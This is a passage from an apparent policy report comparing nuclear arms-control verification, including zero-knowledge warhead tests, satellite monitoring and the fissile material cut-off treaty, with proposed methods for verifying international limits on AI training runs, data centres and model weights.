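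2. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket.
3. Bob counts the marbles in both buckets. If each holds 100, Alice passes.

Bob sees only the number 100, which he already knew. If the cups held 30 and 25, Alice could prepare buckets of 70 and 75, but she would pass only if Bob happened to match each bucket with the right cup. Her chance of passing *k* rounds is (1/2)^*k*, or about 3 per cent for five rounds.

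The warhead test uses neutrons instead of marbles:

1. The two sides choose a reference warhead that the inspector has reason to think genuine, such as one from a deployed missile. They also agree on a total count, *N*ₘₐₓ.
2. The host secretly prepares two grids of bubble detectors, in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. At every point of each grid, it loads *N*ₘₐₓ minus the number of bubbles that the reference warhead would produce there.
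3. The inspector decides which grid to use for the reference warhead and which for the object under test.
4. The host sends a beam of neutrons through each object, which adds bubbles to the grid behind it.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the objects match, every point shows *N*ₘₐₓ, apart from random variation.

In one of their simulations, described by Glaser and Goldston (2015), *N*ₘₐₓ was 5,000, so the random variation was about √5,000, or 71. Suppose the reference warhead would add 1,200 bubbles at some point, so the host loads 3,800 there. If a fake adds 1,500 instead, the count is 5,300, which differs from 5,000 by more than four times the usual variation. In simulations with a highly simplified model of a warhead's core, the 2012 version, which used electronic detectors, could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium or its replacement with lead. In a later paper, *Toward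 a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, the three wrote that they still had to demonstrate a practical system that ruled out snooping.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia reviewed the 2014 design in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They thought its best feature was that the inspector chooses after the host has prepared everything. They also liked that the host could hand over the detectors after a successful test, since the inspector could then check that they worked without learning any secrets.

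Their main objection was that the test shows only that objects match, so a set of empty containers would pass. Inspectors would therefore need some other proof that the reference warhead was real, and an unbroken chain of custody for it between inspections.

Marleau and colleagues also warned that a failed test can leak the secret. If the neutron beam never came on, the detectors would show the exact negative image of the warhead that the host had loaded. A slightly misplaced warhead would reveal some of its edges, and small errors could add up over many tests. A computer can repeat a zero-knowledge proof thousands of times, but each warhead measurement might take tens of minutes to hours.

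### The neutral cluster

Shavit wanted inspectors to be able to check a training transcript, the record of how a developer trained a model, without reading it. His procedure has five steps:

1. The developer gives the inspectors hashes of the settings, the training data and the model's weights at various stages.
2. The inspectors choose which segments of the training run to test. The developer may have to disclose a few basic facts to help them choose, such as how far the weights moved between two stages.
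3. The developer brings the real data, settings and weights for those segments to a neutral cluster, a group of chips that both sides trust. It has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage.
4. The cluster hashes what the developer has brought and compares the results with the hashes from the first step. It then reruns the chosen segments and checks that they lead to the weights recorded by the developer's chips.
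5. The inspectors learn only whether the developer passed. A failure leads to an investigation. After a pass, the cluster can run further programs to check the rules themselves, for instance by testing the model's skills or searching a sample of its data.

As in the marble game, the developer has to commit before the inspectors choose. Because it has already handed over the hashes, it cannot rewrite a segment after learning that the inspectors want to see it.

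Shavit's neutral cluster is an information barrier, not a zero-knowledge test. He judged zero-knowledge proofs far too slow for long calculations on models with billions of weights, and would use them only for small claims, such as the distance between two sets of weights. Everything else has to enter the cluster in readable form, so the two sides face the difficulty that Glaser, Barak and Goldston were trying to avoid: both must trust the same complicated electronic device, although they have opposite interests in what it does. Shavit cites none of the research on information barriers. His precedent for a neutral cluster is the US Census Bureau's secure centres for researchers, which protect data from misuse by those researchers rather than from a foreign intelligence service.

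He leaves open whether a third party would run the cluster or the two sides would oversee it together. Coe and Vaynman also think third parties might avoid the trade-off, but only if both sides trust them to report violations and to keep spies out, which the inspectors in Iraq failed to do.

Baker and colleagues describe a joint arrangement in more detail. The inspecting side would supply, guard and operate the chips in an inner room. The developer's side would control an outer room around it, block radio signals, search people as they left and limit the data going out. Neither side would have to trust the other's guards. They would still have to agree on which chips to use, because a rerun works best on the type the developer used, and the inspectors may suspect that type has hidden functions. The developer could instead convert the code to run on the inspectors' chips. Imitating the original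 chips in software would also avoid the problem, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that it would take about 10,000 times as much computing.

Some AI chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which is meant to let an approved program use secret data without revealing it to the chip's operator. The UK AI Security Institute tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, running safety tests on data the participants wanted to keep confidential. Because the participants were cooperating, the pilot is weak evidence of how the feature would perform against a hostile state. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own versions of this and related security hardware and in those of its competitor AMD.

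### How much the question requires

The three methods differ most in how much secret information has to go into the equipment.

| | Counting covered warheads | Zero-knowledge warhead test | Neutral cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the equipment | The host | The host, which also loads the detectors | The inspecting side, in Baker and colleagues' version |
| What the inspectors must trust | Very little beyond their own count | The reference warhead | The chips, and the developer's records of the run |
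| What the owner must trust | The covers | That no test will fail by accident | That only the agreed answers leave the building |
| Secret information in the equipment | None | A negative image of the warhead | Training data, code and weights |

A reference object is useful for warheads because a state may have hundreds of the same design. No permitted training run could serve as a reference for the others, since developers change the data, code and size each time. Inspectors would instead have to test for agreed properties, which has the long-standing problem that the owner knows the thresholds. A developer who knew which test of cyberattack skills the cluster would use might train the model to do badly on it.

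The cluster's short answers protect the model very well. A pass or fail is a single bit, while a trillion-weight model takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so inspectors receiving a million answers a day would need about 44,000 years to extract it. But they could discover smaller secrets quickly. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one number among a million, so inspectors who could ask any question would soon know a model's exact size.

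The developer would therefore want to approve every program before it ran, which conflicts with Shavit's suggestion that inspectors keep some of their tests secret. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and suggest that the cluster could instead restrict what the tests can do, for instance by letting them run a model but not read individual weights.

Negotiators can avoid much of this problem by choosing a simpler rule than one about training data or a model's abilities. Inspectors could check a limit on the size of training runs largely from power use and running time. To check a limit on the number of chips, they would only need to count the chips, as with the covered warheads.

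### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. He imagines a treaty under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance. Each side fears spying, so it restricts what inspectors see. This leaves doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the treaty use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying.

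AI could speed up the cycle, because software that detects a forbidden run can also find secrets in reports that seem harmless. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and breakdown records might show how reliable a country's computing is. A state also has to consider what its rival could learn from the same reports with better software in ten years.

Daley's historical evidence concerns the political part of the cycle. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, but neither number was based on seismology. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a state could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How practical this was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and supporters and opponents each emphasised the assumptions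 that suited them.

Better monitoring has sometimes made agreement easier. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which required no access, for the success of SALT I after similar talks failed in 1964. Better analysis of inspection data is less clearly helpful. It lowers *a*ₘᵢₙ, because inspectors can detect cheating with less access, but it also lowers *a*ₘₐₓ, because the same access reveals more. Agreement becomes harder only if the second effect is larger. Daley shows that this could happen but not that it will, and he gives no measurements of what an AI inspection would reveal.

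Baker and colleagues had proposed partial answers a year earlier. Both sides would use monitoring devices of the same simple, published design, and the developer would physically limit what the devices could send out. If a result was ambiguous, inspectors would ask for an explanation before demanding closer checks, and those checks would cover only that issue. This could slow the cycle, since a doubt about one data centre would not justify more access to all of them.

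Baker and colleagues also want several independent kinds of evidence, so that inspectors don't have to make one method more intrusive to make up for its weaknesses. But some of these extra methods create the risk Daley describes. Devices that record the traffic between chips are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the inspectors have the key, and either could weaken the data centre's security. Whistleblower programmes would give a rival's inspectors regular meetings with AI engineers. Baker and colleagues would restrict the conversations to agreed subjects, but an intelligence service could still use the meetings to find recruits.

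Daley's own remedy is "filterability". The inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and experts should test how much the answers reveal when someone combines many of them. He says researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six small verification tasks, but considers the approach unproven against a state. Even a perfect filter would cover only the information inspectors handle. Each side's intelligence agencies could still combine the official answers with satellite images, power consumption and hiring records.

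## National technical means: watching from outside

A satellite can photograph a missile base without the owner's permission. The first agreements to limit long-range nuclear missiles, in 1972, relied entirely on national technical means for verification, the satellites, radars and other remote sensors that each side operated itself. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's sensors and not to impede verification through deliberate concealment. These promises are easy to overlook when borrowing the idea for AI.

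### Two duties

Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) has three paragraphs. The first requires each side's use of its national technical means to be consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. The second forbids interfering with the other side's means, and the third forbids "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". The *Interim Agreement* (1972), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on the same day to freeze their offensive missiles, contains the same three paragraphs.

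Neither text lists the sensors it covers. Woolf names photographic satellites, radar installations and electronic surveillance, and notes that both countries would have used them without any treaty. The 1972 treaty limited what the observed state could do in response. According to Gleason (2020), it was the first to formally ban interference. Baker gives jamming a satellite and putting nets over mobile missiles as examples of what such rules forbid. Deliberately hiding something from verification violated the treaty, even if nobody learned what was hidden.

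The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could continue to do so. Woolf adds that the agreements did not specify which activities would impede verification. A joint commission discussed ambiguous cases, including unintended interference.

The negotiators also chose limits that satellites could check. The *Interim Agreement* banned building additional fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, and the two sides agreed not to enlarge existing silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent. The United States also wanted to ban mobile missiles, because limits on them would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union refused and the agreement left them out. Silos are much easier to find. Digging one for an American Minuteman missile produced about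 1,100 cubic metres of earth, according to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025). Over two months in 2021, analysts outside government used satellite images to reveal hundreds of new silos in northern China.

### Making weapons easier to tell apart

Later treaties required states to help the other side monitor them by satellite. SALT II set different limits for similar weapons, such as bombers that could carry nuclear cruise missiles and bombers that could not, so the two kinds had to have "externally observable differences". For new types, the difference had to be related to the weapon's function, so painting them differently would not have been enough.

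The INF Treaty added open display. Up to six times a year, either side could name a base for long-range mobile missiles. Within six hours the owner had to open the missile shelters' roofs and move the missiles and launchers outside, where they stayed until twelve hours after the request. Woolf explains that this was meant to deter states from hiding banned missiles at bases for permitted ones. START allowed seven requests a year and extended the practice to bombers, with up to twelve hours to prepare.

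Both treaties still allowed some cover. INF exempted normal training and maintenance practices within deployment areas, including shelters that protected missiles from the weather. Open display compensated for this by requiring the owner to open its shelters on request.

### Spies, companies and international networks

National technical means overlap with espionage because the same satellite can serve both. Woolf distinguishes them by what a government wants to know. Intelligence agencies may want a missile's exact capabilities, while verification may require only the number of missiles. Legal protection also differs. Bribing an engineer may reveal more than a satellite can, but the 1972 duties do not prohibit a state from interfering with a spy's work.

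Private companies sell similar satellite pictures. Governments can publish these more freely than their own pictures, because their own may reveal how good their secret satellites are. In August 2019 President Trump posted a classified photograph of a failed Iranian missile launch. Private analysts worked out which American satellite had probably taken it, and the picture showed that such satellites could achieve a resolution of at least 10 centimetres. According to Morić and Korda, that is about three times as sharp as most high-resolution commercial images. But the 1972 clauses protect only the other party's *national* technical means, and it is unclear whether these include a private company's satellite.

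Baker lists the International Monitoring System, the test ban treaty's sensor network, among national technical means. Its stations detect explosions from a distance, but an international body runs them and shares the data with member states. Those states can examine the same recordings and dispute one another's conclusions, whereas a government can keep its own satellite's findings secret or release only those that suit it.

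### After New START

Russia stopped exchanging data and notifications under New START in 2023, and the United States did the same in response. American officials then had to judge Russian compliance mainly from outside, and concluded that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits but may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this assessment came from national technical means. It suggests that remote monitoring could rule out a large violation but not settle whether there had been a small one.

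In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but apparently had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. With inspectors unlikely to return soon, the Federation and others have argued for agreements that satellites could verify.

Morić and Korda call their version "cooperative technical means". Instead of merely leaving the satellites alone, each state would help them:

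- At an agreed time, it would open the silos the other side had chosen, so that a passing satellite could check for missiles.
- It would put identifying codes on mobile launchers and bombers, large enough to read from space.
- It would count each missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads, or uncover its re-entry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads) for satellites to count.

The images could not show whether a re-entry vehicle held a warhead or was a decoy, but they would set an upper limit on the number of warheads. They might not even show whether a launcher was loaded. In one commercial image of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the five bumps inside were missile canisters or protective water seals, though government satellites would probably do better.

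They say that with full cooperation, satellites could provide as much mutual transparency as New START did, but they concede that the chance of detecting violations would be lower at first. The concession is more convincing, because satellites cannot inspect a warhead or look inside a closed store. Leaving out inspectors removes one obstacle to agreement, but the proposal still requires Russia to resume exchanging data, which it had stopped doing. Russian officials have also said they will not discuss arms control separately from the wider relationship with the United States, and China rejects limits on its arsenal for now.

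UNIDIR (2025) suggests "demonstrative verification", which would not require negotiation. A state would make a commitment on its own, publish how others could check it, and let them do so with commercial or public satellites. This would suit a government that wanted to prove its restraint, but others would have no right to look at anything it chose not to show.

### Finding a data centre

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres and classifies five of them as national technical means.

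| Method | Possible sign of a data centre | Possible evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Cooling equipment, heat, deliveries of computers | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Energy monitoring | Enough electricity for a large number of chips | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs data | More imported chips than declared sites need | Make chips at home or use older ones |
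| Financial intelligence | Large or unusual purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff, contractors or neighbours | Keep the project small and secret |

Wasil and colleagues define national technical means much more broadly than the treaties do, including any method that a state can use without the suspect's approval. They count whistleblowers, who are not a technical means, and suggest obtaining data about the electricity grid through espionage. These sources may be useful, but a treaty that copied the 1972 wording would not clearly protect them. For example, a government that arrested a whistleblower could argue that it had not interfered with anyone's sensors.

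Wasil and colleagues drew up the list from earlier research and informal interviews, so it does not show how often each method would succeed. The list still shows why a state would combine methods. An underground site may be hard to photograph, but it needs electricity and chips. Someone has to pay for the hardware at a site inside a power plant, even though the site may not stand out on the grid.

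The largest AI data centres are easy to see from above. They can go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so satellites would usually have months to photograph the construction before training could begin. Radar satellites can follow the work at night and through cloud. In terms of Nitze's standard, another state could start to respond before the violator had gained any advantage.

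A smaller site may give no such warning. A new silo requires excavation, but an owner could install 10,000 chips in an existing warehouse or factory. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a state could also divide its chips among several small sites.

Epoch AI's database, which covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's working AI computing capacity, relies partly on building permits and company disclosures. A government hiding a site would not publish these. Even without deception, the estimate is so uncertain that the database could be missing from about a fifth to more than two thirds of that capacity.

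### Estimating how much computing it holds

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the building must remove. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how the group identifies and measures chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images, then infers the site's total power capacity. The whole site typically needs about 1.3 times as much power as its computers.

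The method is imprecise. TechSpot reports that Epoch's model uses the number and diameter of the cooling fans and the size of each unit, but that its capacity estimates can vary by up to a factor of two depending on how fast the fans run. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. Treaty partners would need a procedure detailed enough for each of them to repeat.

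An inspectorate would then have to convert power into computing. If the chips draw a power of *P* watts, achieve *e* operations per joule of energy and run for *t* seconds, they complete

*C* = *P* × *e* × *t*

operations. For the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, counting the power for cooling and networking, *e* is about 2.7 × 10¹¹. Their site draws 15 megawatts and completes a run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A site with the same chips but a tenth of the power would need 1,000 days. A reliable power estimate can therefore rule out some violations without anyone entering the building, provided the observer knows roughly which chips are inside.

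A Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how much the type of chip matters. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put its computing capacity at the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, with 237 megawatts of power for the computers. The group projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Computing capacity would rise about 4.5-fold while power rose by only two thirds, so each megawatt would support about 2.7 times as much computing. If an observer could not tell whether the site held the older or newer mix of chips, and their power estimate was uncertain by a factor of two, their highest estimate of computing capacity would be more than five times their lowest.

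Better chips also make a secret site easier to hide. At Omaha's current ratio of power to computing capacity, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 15 megawatts, including cooling and other overheads. At the ratio projected for 2028, they would need less than 6 megawatts.

Customs and sales records can narrow the estimate by showing which chips the owner bought. Epoch considers which chips are available when it estimates a site's capacity. A state that smuggled chips or made its own would leave fewer records, so the estimate would be least reliable for the states that other governments had most reason to worry about.

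### Seeing what the chips are doing

Satellite images reveal very little about what a data centre is used for. Epoch lists Google as the owner of the chips in Omaha, but marks its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". If it is hard to tell who uses a known commercial site in the United States, it will be much harder to tell from outside what model a secret site is training.

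Wasil and colleagues accept that national technical means are poor at identifying violations in software. An informant or an intelligence agency that had intercepted the developer's messages might know what a site was training, but the term "national technical means" did not originally cover such human and secret sources. Remote sensing can direct inspectors to a building, but they would then need access to the chips or their records.

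### The two duties and AI

Baker's April 2023 study lists the bans on interference and concealment among the methods that made nuclear monitoring more reliable, but the AI lessons in his summary are mostly about checks built into chips and a limited first inspection system that states could expand later. The two bans also have no direct role in Shavit's main checks, because the evidence comes from the chips themselves. The nearest equivalent to the ban on interference in Shavit's design is a technical requirement that chips accept only signed firmware.

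In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth borrowed a related idea when they suggested limiting features that outsiders could observe in military AI systems. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed that commitments similar to START's could protect the remote sensing of data centres from interference, but they gave this only one sentence and did not mention concealment in it.

A ban on interference should be fairly easy to carry over to an AI treaty. Baker quotes Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, who recalled it as one of the earliest and easiest points of agreement. But an AI treaty could no longer rely on New START to protect the satellites. Gleason and Riesbeck warned that the formal bans on interference would expire with New START in *Noninterference with National Technical Means*. Negotiators would have to write a new ban and decide whether it also protected the commercial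 satellites on which Epoch depends.

Concealment is harder to define. A data centre has a roof, and its owner may have ordinary commercial reasons to generate power on site, cool the chips with lake water or keep customers' names secret. If negotiators copied the exemption for current construction practices, they would allow much of what makes a data centre hard to monitor. They would have to name the practices they wanted to forbid, such as covering the cooling equipment or building large underground sites without declaring them. They could also adapt open display by requiring owners to keep cooling equipment outdoors and publish the site's electricity readings.

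Distinguishing features would be even harder to apply to data centres. SALT II could require a visible difference between two kinds of bomber, but a data centre's suitability for large training runs depends in large part on the fast connections between its chips, which are indoors. States might do better to follow the SALT I negotiators of 1972 and limit something that satellites can see, such as the number of sites that use more than a certain amount of power. They would have to lower that threshold as chips improved, and each reduction would bring more ordinary buildings under suspicion.

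## Verifying production instead of stockpiles: training as enrichment, weights as weapons

Satellites can find a large data centre, but the model it produces fits on a portable drive, so the AI proposals concentrate on training. Nuclear inspectors made a similar choice. Baker explains that the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium largely because obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple.

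The argument for inspecting production has four premises:

1. Anyone can copy and hide finished weights, so inspectors cannot count them.
2. Making the weights requires scarce equipment that outsiders can find.
3. Making them takes long enough for inspectors to catch a violation.
4. There is no easy other way to get them.

Shavit relies on all four, although he does not set them out as a single argument. Barnett (2026) gives a fuller version in *The Closing Window*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run it afterwards. He would therefore ban training above a certain size but let people keep using existing models.

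Model weights are easy to copy, which is the reason to inspect training instead of stockpiles. It also makes any failure permanent, because if a forbidden model gets past the inspectors or reaches its users by another route, the inspectors have no stockpile to count later.

### A treaty that would leave old stocks alone

The closest nuclear precedent is the proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty, which would ban the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons. The 1995 negotiating mandate, quoted in UNIDIR's *Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty*, calls for an "internationally and effectively verifiable" ban. Podvig (2024) writes in *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process* that the mandate explicitly covers only future production, but that states accepted it on the understanding that they could raise past production during the talks.

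The simplest version would leave existing stocks out. Stricter versions would require states to declare some or all of their material, or eliminate it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM, 2009), a group of independent experts, describes an option in between, under which states would promise never to use their civilian and surplus stocks for weapons.

Supporters of the simple version say it would limit the growth of arsenals, bring inspectors to plants in countries outside the NPT, and be easier to negotiate. Opponents fear that states without nuclear weapons would lose their leverage over the stocks others already hold.

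According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, inspectors would mainly watch enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. They would also have to track any new material made for civilian use to make sure nobody put it into a weapon. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judges that inspectors could use many IAEA tools directly for this work. But the agency would need new agreements with the nuclear-armed states, including on how to study former military plants without exposing their secrets.

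The United Nations General Assembly started the process in 1993, and Podvig found the negotiating forum still deadlocked in 2024. So although the treaty offers a well-developed argument for verifying production, it offers no record of doing so in the states that matter most. The IAEA's experience comes from states without nuclear weapons, where it checks stocks as well as production.

Leaving old stocks alone would be riskier with AI than with uranium. A kilogram of uranium in one warhead cannot be used in another, so an old stock can supply only a limited number of weapons. States can also reduce their uranium stocks. Russia diluted about 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into power-station fuel under an agreement with the United States. The United States eliminated or converted about 163 tonnes of its own.

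No comparable method exists for weights. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. Ordinary training puts many copies of a model on different chips and in saved checkpoints, and a developer could have extracted another copy before inspectors arrived. A state might delete every copy it had and still be unable to prove it. An AI cut-off would therefore leave every earlier model available indefinitely, for use and as a starting point for further training.

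### Most of the enrichment comes before the violation

In his comparison with the IAEA, Shavit writes that centrifuges used to make reactor fuel can make bomb material if they are "just run for longer and in a different configuration". The extra time needed is less than this suggests.

An enrichment plant divides its feed into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Each stream has a value that depends on *x*, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

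*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)].

If *P*, *W* and *F* are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, the work is

*S* = *P* *V*(*x*ₚ) + *W* *V*(*x*_w) − *F* *V*(*x*_f).

Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235. With tails of 0.3 per cent, making one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 193 units. Now suppose the plant does this in two stages, and that the tails of the second stage are at the natural level, so that they can go back into the first:

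- Making 23.6 kilograms of 4.5 per cent uranium, a normal fuel for power stations, takes about 147 units.
- Enriching that fuel to one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 46 more.

The plant has done 76 per cent of the work while its product is still ordinary fuel, because most of the effort in enrichment goes into removing the other isotope, uranium-238. By the time the product reaches 4.5 per cent uranium-235, the plant has already removed about nine tenths of the material it started with.

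This greatly reduces the warning time. The IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is contained in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. A plant that performs 10,000 units a year, less than a tenth of what one large power reactor needs for its fuel, would take 196 days to make this amount from natural uranium, but only 47 days from a stock of 4.5 per cent fuel. Inspectors therefore have to watch the permitted fuel as well as the centrifuges.

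In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues compare training to enrichment, chips to centrifuges and data centres to enrichment plants. They call the analogy imperfect, partly because a capable model has more uses than enriched uranium. If the analogy holds, a permitted model corresponds to the 4.5 per cent fuel, and inspectors need to know how much more work would turn it into a forbidden one.

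### How far a permitted model is from a forbidden one

Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. They then improve the model through reinforcement learning, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples), and distillation (training one model on the answers of another).

The computing needed for these later steps varies widely. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had used about 147,000 chip-hours, mostly for reinforcement learning, to turn its V3 base model into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Training V3 had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours, so the later steps added about 5 per cent. On a 2024 mathematics competition, V3 solved 39 per cent of problems and R1 solved 80 per cent.

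Distillation can take far less computing. In January 2025 researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 worked examples from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. The resulting model, s1, solved 50 per cent of the same competition's problems, up from 27 per cent before fine-tuning. Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B had taken roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much computing as the fine-tuning.

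The American company xAI indicated in July 2025 that it had used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining.

| Starting point | Result | Extra work, compared with the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 per cent uranium | 90 per cent uranium | 31 per cent |
| DeepSeek V3 | R1 | About 5 per cent |
| Qwen2.5-32B | s1 | Less than 0.001 per cent |
| Grok 4 after pretraining | Grok 4 | About 100 per cent |

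No treaty prohibited any of these models, so the figures show only how much computing separated two levels of skill. They also leave out failed experiments, and the figure for s1 leaves out the training of the Google model that supplied the answers. The first row follows from a formula that applies to every centrifuge plant, but no formula gives the other three, which depend on the method, the skill and the help available from better models. A treaty could not set one safe distance between permitted and forbidden models, whereas nuclear inspectors can calculate the work needed to enrich uranium from 4.5 to 90 per cent.

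Small final training steps are hard to detect. DeepSeek's two main reinforcement learning runs used 512 chips, which would draw less than a megawatt, for less than two weeks in total. If the owner of 100,000 chips tried to hide 147,000 chip-hours of similar work, inspectors using Shavit's sampling method would need about 14,400 checks a year for a 90 per cent chance of finding it, compared with 771 in his example. Sampling could not realistically catch a training run as small as s1's.

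A rule could count all the computing used to make a model, including the computing used for the model it started from. R1's total would then be 5 per cent higher than V3's, and a limit just above V3's total would forbid R1. But a violator would still need to hide only the additional 5 per cent. Shavit's scheme could also verify more specific rules, such as a cap on reinforcement learning for writing code in models that score above a certain level on a test. He concedes that fine-tuning an existing large model can cause substantial harm and that small-scale training is outside his scheme. States would have to set the limit on pretraining low enough that no later step using little computing could produce a dangerous model, and they do not know how low that is.

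### Theft and open release

Podvig notes that a state can get fissile material by transfer from another state as well as by producing it, so a cut-off treaty would also need rules for transfers. It is easier to get an AI model's weights without training the model than to get fissile material without producing it.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) considers a scenario in which a state steals the weights of a powerful model from an American developer. In some cases, the thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. Stolen uranium leaves a shortfall in a plant's accounts, but a developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, so there is no shortfall to detect.

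Another is open release, in which a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel. Nuclear weapon designs are also easy to copy, but a design has often not been enough to build a bomb, because the builder still needs the fissile material. Published weights let someone with moderate expertise skip the expensive step of training. Barnett puts the size of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which would fit into the memory of 16 H100s, or two servers. Shavit conceded in 2023 that people could run a forbidden model on consumer graphics cards. Stopping them would mean policing personal computers, which he considered ethically unacceptable.

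Distillation doesn't require a copy of the weights. The s1 team needed only a collection of a model's answers, so a company that keeps its weights secure can still pass on some of a model's skills by selling access to it.

Copying also makes a given detection rate less protective for AI models than for uranium. Suppose inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of noticing each diversion of enough uranium for one weapon. A state that wants ten weapons and diverts the material for one at a time has less than one chance in 1,000 of finishing unnoticed. Diverting everything at once would leave a larger gap for inspectors to find. A developer who faces a 90 per cent chance of detection for one forbidden training run has a one in ten chance of success, and can then make unlimited copies. A model loses its lead as rivals train better ones, so a state that wants to stay ahead must train again and risk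 detection again, but this helps little if the first model is dangerous enough.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "model locking" as a partial answer. Chips would encrypt the weights during training, and nobody could use the model elsewhere without a decryption key. Several parties might have to approve the key's release. The paper notes that the laboratory could still misuse the model internally, so locking would have to accompany limits on training. Barnett also warns that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could.

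States could instead train one model together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares a jointly owned cluster to a central enrichment plant that sends fuel to power stations under IAEA monitoring. The comparison works better if members can use the model remotely than if they receive its weights. A country that receives reactor fuel still needs centrifuges, which most countries lack, to do the remaining quarter of the work of enriching it to weapons grade, whereas a country that receives weights may need only a few servers to run the model.

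### Scarce equipment and time to catch a violation

The premise about scarce equipment is the easiest to defend. Sastry and colleagues report that each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. Chip production may therefore be easier to monitor than centrifuge production in this respect.

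However, developers may not always need to gather the chips in one place. Barnett regards distributed training, which spreads one run across many sites, as one of the main ways to evade a limit, because each site could be small enough to escape monitoring. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic.

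Scher and Thiergart propose physically restricting connections so that a group of, for example, 128 chips could communicate quickly with each other but only very slowly with the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to answer users' questions in text, but too slow for training with other groups. Suppose the 128 chips produce 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, and the connection can carry only that much. Sending one full set of updates for a trillion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, would take 58 days. Compression and less frequent exchanges would reduce the delay, so inspectors would need a wide margin. The same restriction would also slow the theft of weights.

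Training time depends on the size of the site as well as the size of the run. The 10,000 chips described earlier need 100 days to perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Google's Omaha data centre, with the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, could do the same work in about five days at the same efficiency. Inspectors who came once a month could easily arrive after the run had finished. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would take the Omaha site about 73 days. Periodic inspections can therefore interrupt the largest runs, but a low limit on training compute would require continuous monitoring at the largest sites.

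### Falling training costs

Enriching a kilogram of uranium takes the same 193 units of work even as better centrifuges do it faster or with less electricity. By contrast, Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI skill falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Let *H* be the computing needed today and *g* the factor by which it falls each year. After *n* years, a developer needs

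*H*/*gⁿ*.

The table starts from a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today and shows how long it would be before smaller operations could match it.

| Operation | At 3-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s running for 100 days | 2.4 years | 8 months |
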